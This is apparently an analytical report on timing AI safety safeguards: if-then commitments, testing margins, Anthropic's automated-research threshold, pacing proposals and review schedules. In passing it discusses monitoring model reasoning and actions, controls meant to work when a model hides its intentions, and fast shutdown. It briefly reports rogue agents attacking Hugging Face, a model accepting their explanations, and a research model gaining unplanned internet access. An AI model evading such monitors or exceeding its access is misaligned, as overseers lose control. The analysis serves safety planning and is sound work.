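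He then sorted the work into layers by urgency. The top layer includes keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary use. Developers would use automated monitors to watch that reasoning and the models' actions, and would add controls that still work if a model is hiding its intentions. The top layer also includes security, evaluations, and research into when models scheme. He put interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, in the second layer because he thought it too risky to rely on understanding the fundamentals in time.

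He forecast that in 2026 AI would reliably complete eight-hour machine learning engineering tasks. That was somewhat too fast for everyday work, since OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October. A delay of a year or so would give some of the work in his second layer time to produce results, but would not change what belongs in the first layer. One reader objected that a plan with no role for governments leaves out work that might get them involved, such as demonstrations for officials and preparations for an emergency. That objection is stronger now because governments are much more interested in AI than they were in January 2025.

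Google DeepMind reached a similar position with less certainty about dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. They wanted an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers could put in place quickly whenever needed, so they concentrated on methods that fit easily into current model training. Other methods might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

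Google DeepMind is trying to shorten the lead time instead of improving the forecast. If the safeguard in the worked example took three months to install instead of 18, a planner could start in spring 2027 and still have a 90% chance of being ready. The approach depends on AI improving without sudden large jumps, which Shah and colleagues state as an assumption, and it can't help with secure buildings or new laws. It also ties safety to current training methods, so much of the work may need replacing if AI arrives late and developers train it differently.

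#### Handing safety research to AI

Both plans expect AI to do some of the safety research. Hobbhahn hoped that a trusted model could do a hundred years of human research in less than a year. Shah and colleagues expected that if AI started to speed up its own development, people would have too little time to notice and fix new problems without AI's help.

Using AI to speed up research would shorten some lead times much more than others. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months, of which nine are research and nine are construction, approvals and waiting for results. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls to about ten months (0.9 + 9), and no further speedup in research could bring it below nine. AI may therefore greatly speed up work on monitoring software but do very little for the SL5 buildings or DNA laws that already have the longest lead times.

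The work also has to be trustworthy. The model that helped METR study the Hugging Face attack tended to accept the rogue agents' explanations. Deciding which safety problems matter takes judgement, and models are improving more slowly at that. It would be reckless to put off building a safeguard in the expectation that a future model will build it in time.

People can still make that future help more useful. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete line of research could be worth starting, because AIs could later continue it. Hobbhahn suggested that people might write a hundred detailed project proposals for AI to carry out. This preparation partly addresses the problem of research that has to happen in sequence. If people finish two of five steps before AI can help, AI has only three left and starts with a clearer question.

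### The costs of planning too early

A planner who wants to be ready with 90% probability will usually be early. In the worked example, a safeguard finished in mid-2027 would sit idle for more than two years on average before the capability arrived. That costs money, and the safeguard may need rebuilding. It may also get in the way of legitimate scientists, as Anthropic's biology filters do. Planners can reduce the waste by doing the slowest and most general steps first, such as buying land, hiring security staff or passing a law, and leaving details that depend on a particular model until later.

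Planners who prepare for AI to arrive early can look wrong later even if their probabilities were right. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem pointless afterwards. He thought this discouraged people from preparing for early arrival, and that too much public confidence in an early date could make it harder to get attention for a later one.

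Ord expects some people to dismiss the warnings in *AI 2027* if 2027 passes without a transformation, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied to his essay that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time the draft was nearly finished, he had moved it to 2028, but changing the story would have taken too much work.

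Planners can limit this damage by publishing the whole range of dates and explaining why they are acting on the early end. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. If a government explains a DNA-screening law in those terms and transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2029, it won't have to defend the law as though it rested on a failed prediction.

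## Setting triggers, margins and limits on pace

A developer can make its safety plans depend less on forecasts by promising that if a model gains a certain capability, a named safeguard will be in place. The promise is the same whether the capability arrives in 2025 or 2028. Anthropic calls these promises "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model reaches CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two danger levels for biological and chemical weapons, the company will keep filters on the model, control who gets exemptions from them, and protect the model's weights from theft.

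Developers often can't test directly for the threshold in the "if" half of the promise, so they use an early-warning test that a model should pass before it reaches that threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from March 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The safety margin is the gap between the early-warning threshold and the real one, and its size has to account for how often the developer tests.

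The developer also has to say what happens if the safeguard isn't ready, because an if-then commitment without a consequence is only a statement of intent. Anthropic had promised to pause training in that case, but it dropped the promise in February 2026.

Triggers work best for the last steps, such as switching on a filter or restricting access to a model, which take weeks or months. Longer work still needs forecasts, because a safeguard that takes three years to build has to be well under way before a test gives any warning.

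### Why margins must follow the pace

A model can cross the warning line the day after a test, and the developer won't find out until the next one. If tests come every six months and models gain 14 ECI points a year, a model could gain 7 points before anyone noticed. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the unnoticed gain could reach 14 points, and the developer would have to test every three months to keep it to 7.

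Halving the interval isn't enough if the developer also needs time to respond. Running the tests and installing the safeguard may take as long as before, however fast the models improve. The margin has to cover all of it:

> margin ≥ pace × (testing interval + time to run the tests + time to install the safeguard)

Suppose the tests take one month and installing an existing safeguard takes three. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the ECI score at which a given danger begins, but the example shows how quickly a margin shrinks.

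| Pace (points a year) | Margin (points) | How long the margin lasts | Longest safe testing interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11.7 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 28 | 11.7 | 5 months | 1 month |
| 28 | 23.3 | 10 months | 6 months |

If the developer kept the old margin at the new pace, it would have to start a month-long round of tests every month. It would do better to widen the margin by acting on an easier test, or to shorten the installation by rehearsing it.

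Anthropic changed its rules in the opposite direction in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. That was a reasonable trade at the time. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin. But it kept a rule requiring new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, so faster growth in compute would still trigger more frequent tests. At twelvefold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months, or 3.3 months if the pace doubles.

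Anthropic's current policy schedules risk reports mainly by the calendar. The company publishes one every three to six months, and adds an analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a report covering six months has to cover as much progress as once took a year.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

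The best test of triggers so far is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

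Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July to exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If slower compute growth halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it again, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress might then stay steady rather than accelerate out of control. But if compute growth slows around 2028, AI could be doing most of the research by then without meeting the second test. The danger that people lose track of what AI is doing in the laboratory depends on how much of the work it does, not on the overall pace. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

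#### August: not met

In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in private. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that the unredacted report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

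METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the line, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by November Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy. More measurement would not have settled the matter quickly, because even with data up to October, METR's confidence interval for the speed-up ran from well below two to well above it.

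When the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that its models were far enough from a threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 would almost certainly not have met that standard. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is. The older rule is safer because under it, a near miss with wide error bars is a reason to act. It would sometimes cause false alarms, but most of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold is worth doing anyway.

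#### November: met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents for Anthropic's share offering. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models.

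The two statements are compatible, and there is a good reason to let a forecast set off a trigger. Benchmark scores show a faster pace only months after the research that caused it, so a developer that waits for the scores to confirm the change may use up its whole margin. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and 10 November, which at double speed is almost eight months of progress at the old rate.

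Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models are among the things METR could not share. Another company could just as easily use an unpublished forecast to deny that it was near a threshold. Developers who use forecasts this way should write them down with dates and probabilities and give them to an outside evaluator, who can score them later even if the forecasts stay secret.

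Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared first in the prospectus because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one.

#### Who judged, and what followed

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is due to elect most of the board. Anthropic selects its outside reviewers, but the Trust must approve them and they cannot have a financial interest in the company. Mother Jones notes that evaluators get access only at the companies' discretion, so they are far less independent than bank examiners. Anthropic accepts in its policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough.

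Outside review was still useful. In its May review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Six months later, Anthropic met the threshold through such an acceleration.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have made its AI much harder to steal by this point, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. The plan also includes systematic alignment tests of its models, externally reviewed risk reports, and a team that is better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try.

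Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved the last of these for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months early. Some of the monitoring is also in place. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and software checked every action before it happened, blocking about one decision in 47,000.

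But in the 10 November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, although an if-then commitment is supposed to settle those implications beforehand.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state-backed user nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models have strong protections and its own need to catch up. Neither condition looks likely to be met while the leading US companies are a few months apart.

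The external review requirement may also have a loophole. It applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any existing model that meets it, so the requirement, read literally, may not apply to anything yet. Anthropic could fix this by making the requirement start when it declares the threshold met.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sets out the broader dispute over specific commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February rewrite, thinks they were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Critics reply that people had relied on the old promises. Both have a point. Anthropic found that detailed rules went out of date, but a trigger does little to constrain a developer that can rewrite it when close to meeting it. Anthropic's July revision came one week before the date on which the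 August report assessed its models. The revision probably didn't change the verdict, because the overall pace was rising, but a fixed notice period for changes would remove any doubt about whether it had.

### Slowing down on purpose

When a safeguard can't be ready in time, the remaining option is pacing: slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed this in September 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

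His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

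Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

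That is a good answer for alignment research, but a weaker one for the safeguards that take longest to put in place. Even without a capable model to study, developers could have used extra time in 2023 to secure their weights, and governments could have used it to pass DNA-screening laws.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

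The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, exempting safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The table shows the effect of the waiting period if each model must help build the next and training takes six weeks, roughly the interval between the three unreleased models METR saw at Anthropic. The last column assumes instead that training takes no time.

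| Waiting period | Time between generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | No limit |
| 14 days | 8 weeks | 26 |
| 60 days | 15 weeks | 6 |
| 90 days | 19 weeks | 4 |

These figures overstate the slowdown, because older models keep working during the wait. A 14-day wait has little effect today. The longer waits would matter most if AI made training and research very fast, because people would still have two or three months to study each generation.

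Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that no incident prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

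OpenAI's pauses were shorter. Axios reported in August that the company was halting some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release. Fast shutdown helps with any trigger because it shortens the response time that the margin must cover.

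Government action so far has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January. These measures don't limit the pace of AI development, though they could make such a limit easier to enforce.

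### Objections to pacing

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams will protect those companies from competition. He also points out that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. Anthropic certainly has mixed motives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's share-offering documents as describing a business built on automating AI research. In that reading, any limit on pace beyond embedded evaluators has to apply to the whole industry.

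Anthropic's bills also give it a reason not to delay. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is about $8 billion every six weeks, though Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers during a delay. A waiting period would hurt most the companies whose AI contributes most to research, so it seems unlikely to entrench them. Le Pogam's objection applies better to paperwork rules, and lawmakers could exempt small developers from those.

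Rivals are a harder problem. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Google has still released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are usually 6 to 12 months behind. A company that delayed by six weeks on its own could therefore lose much of its lead. If every US company delayed for the year or two that Amodei thinks alignment needs, the delay would exceed the whole US lead over China.

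He wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China, and those controls could widen the US lead. Unless they do, or China slows down too, the United States can't take the full delay and stay ahead. It can delay by a few months and still stay ahead, provided the US companies do so together.

Any agreement also needs checking, and Amodei admits that verifying compliance by authoritarian governments would be difficult. In the US, Anthropic has promised six METR staff employee-like access, but a company that grants access can withdraw it or, as Anthropic's redactions showed, limit what the evaluators publish. A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on the rate of progress, because evaluators can look in a company's logs to see whether a new model worked on research during its first 60 days. To check a limit on the rate of progress, they would have to agree on an index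 of progress, which is disputed.

Delay also harms people by postponing AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay would lose a fiftieth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. This assumes that benefits to later generations make up for deaths during the delay, which not everyone will accept. Existing models would keep helping researchers during the delay, so the actual loss would be smaller.

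Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the best practice Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate" and points out that the company's strategy involves racing towards superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones describes the fear of a disaster that soon as an outlier even among people who worry about AI.

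For the planner in the last section, a six-week delay would lower the chance of finishing a safeguard late from 34% to about 31%, which supports the critics' view that these measures are too small. Amodei presents them as first steps, and Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. A company that has practised stopping can probably do it again faster, but the delays so far are much too short to make up for safeguards that are a year or more behind.

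### A review routine

A planner should set a schedule, decide which measurements would change it, and check them regularly. An annual review is too slow. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and by October Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why it already needed an update. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% in that time.

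A full review every three months, with a short check after each major model release, suits the current pace. If the pace doubles, the reviews should come twice as often. The cut-offs below are suggestions based on the evidence so far.

| What to check | How often | Start work earlier if | Start work later if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record ECI score | Each major release | Two records in a row beat the trend's 90% range | The record falls below the range |
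| METR's time horizon | Each METR update | Doubling time drops below 3 months | Doubling time rises above 5 months |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Every 3 months | It passes one half | It stays near a quarter for a year |
| Hacking tests with active defenders | Each major release | Any model succeeds reliably | Models still fail in late 2027 |
| Lag of open-weight models in hacking | Each major open release | It drops below 4 months | It rises above 10 months |
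| Laboratory trials in biology | Each new result | Novices with AI succeed three times as often | A large trial rules out a 1.5-fold gain |
| Spending on chips and data centres | Quarterly results | Growth speeds up again | Companies cancel large sites |

The third row comes from an index Anthropic created to measure how much of its research AI does. Claude's share on this index was about a quarter in August. The index is a leading indicator because AI takes over the work before the resulting models appear in any benchmark. Anthropic is the only company that publishes the index in this form, though it has urged others to do the same.

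Each reading should change only the dates it bears on. Cancelled data centres would take two or three years to weaken new models, so they are no reason to delay work due in 2027. A change in doubling time moves a date by a simple amount:

> change in arrival date = doublings remaining × change in doubling time

A capability that is three doublings away arrives about four months later if the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 5, and about three months sooner if it falls to 2.5.

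Planners should also check their safeguards every month. If a project slips by two months, the planner may need a temporary measure to cover the gap, even if the forecast hasn't changed. A serious incident should prompt a review within days, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face can reveal more about what models can do than three months of scores.

Because being late is usually worse than being early, one strong reading should be enough to bring work forward. A planner should push work back only when two successive reviews and at least two indicators that don't share the same tests support the delay.
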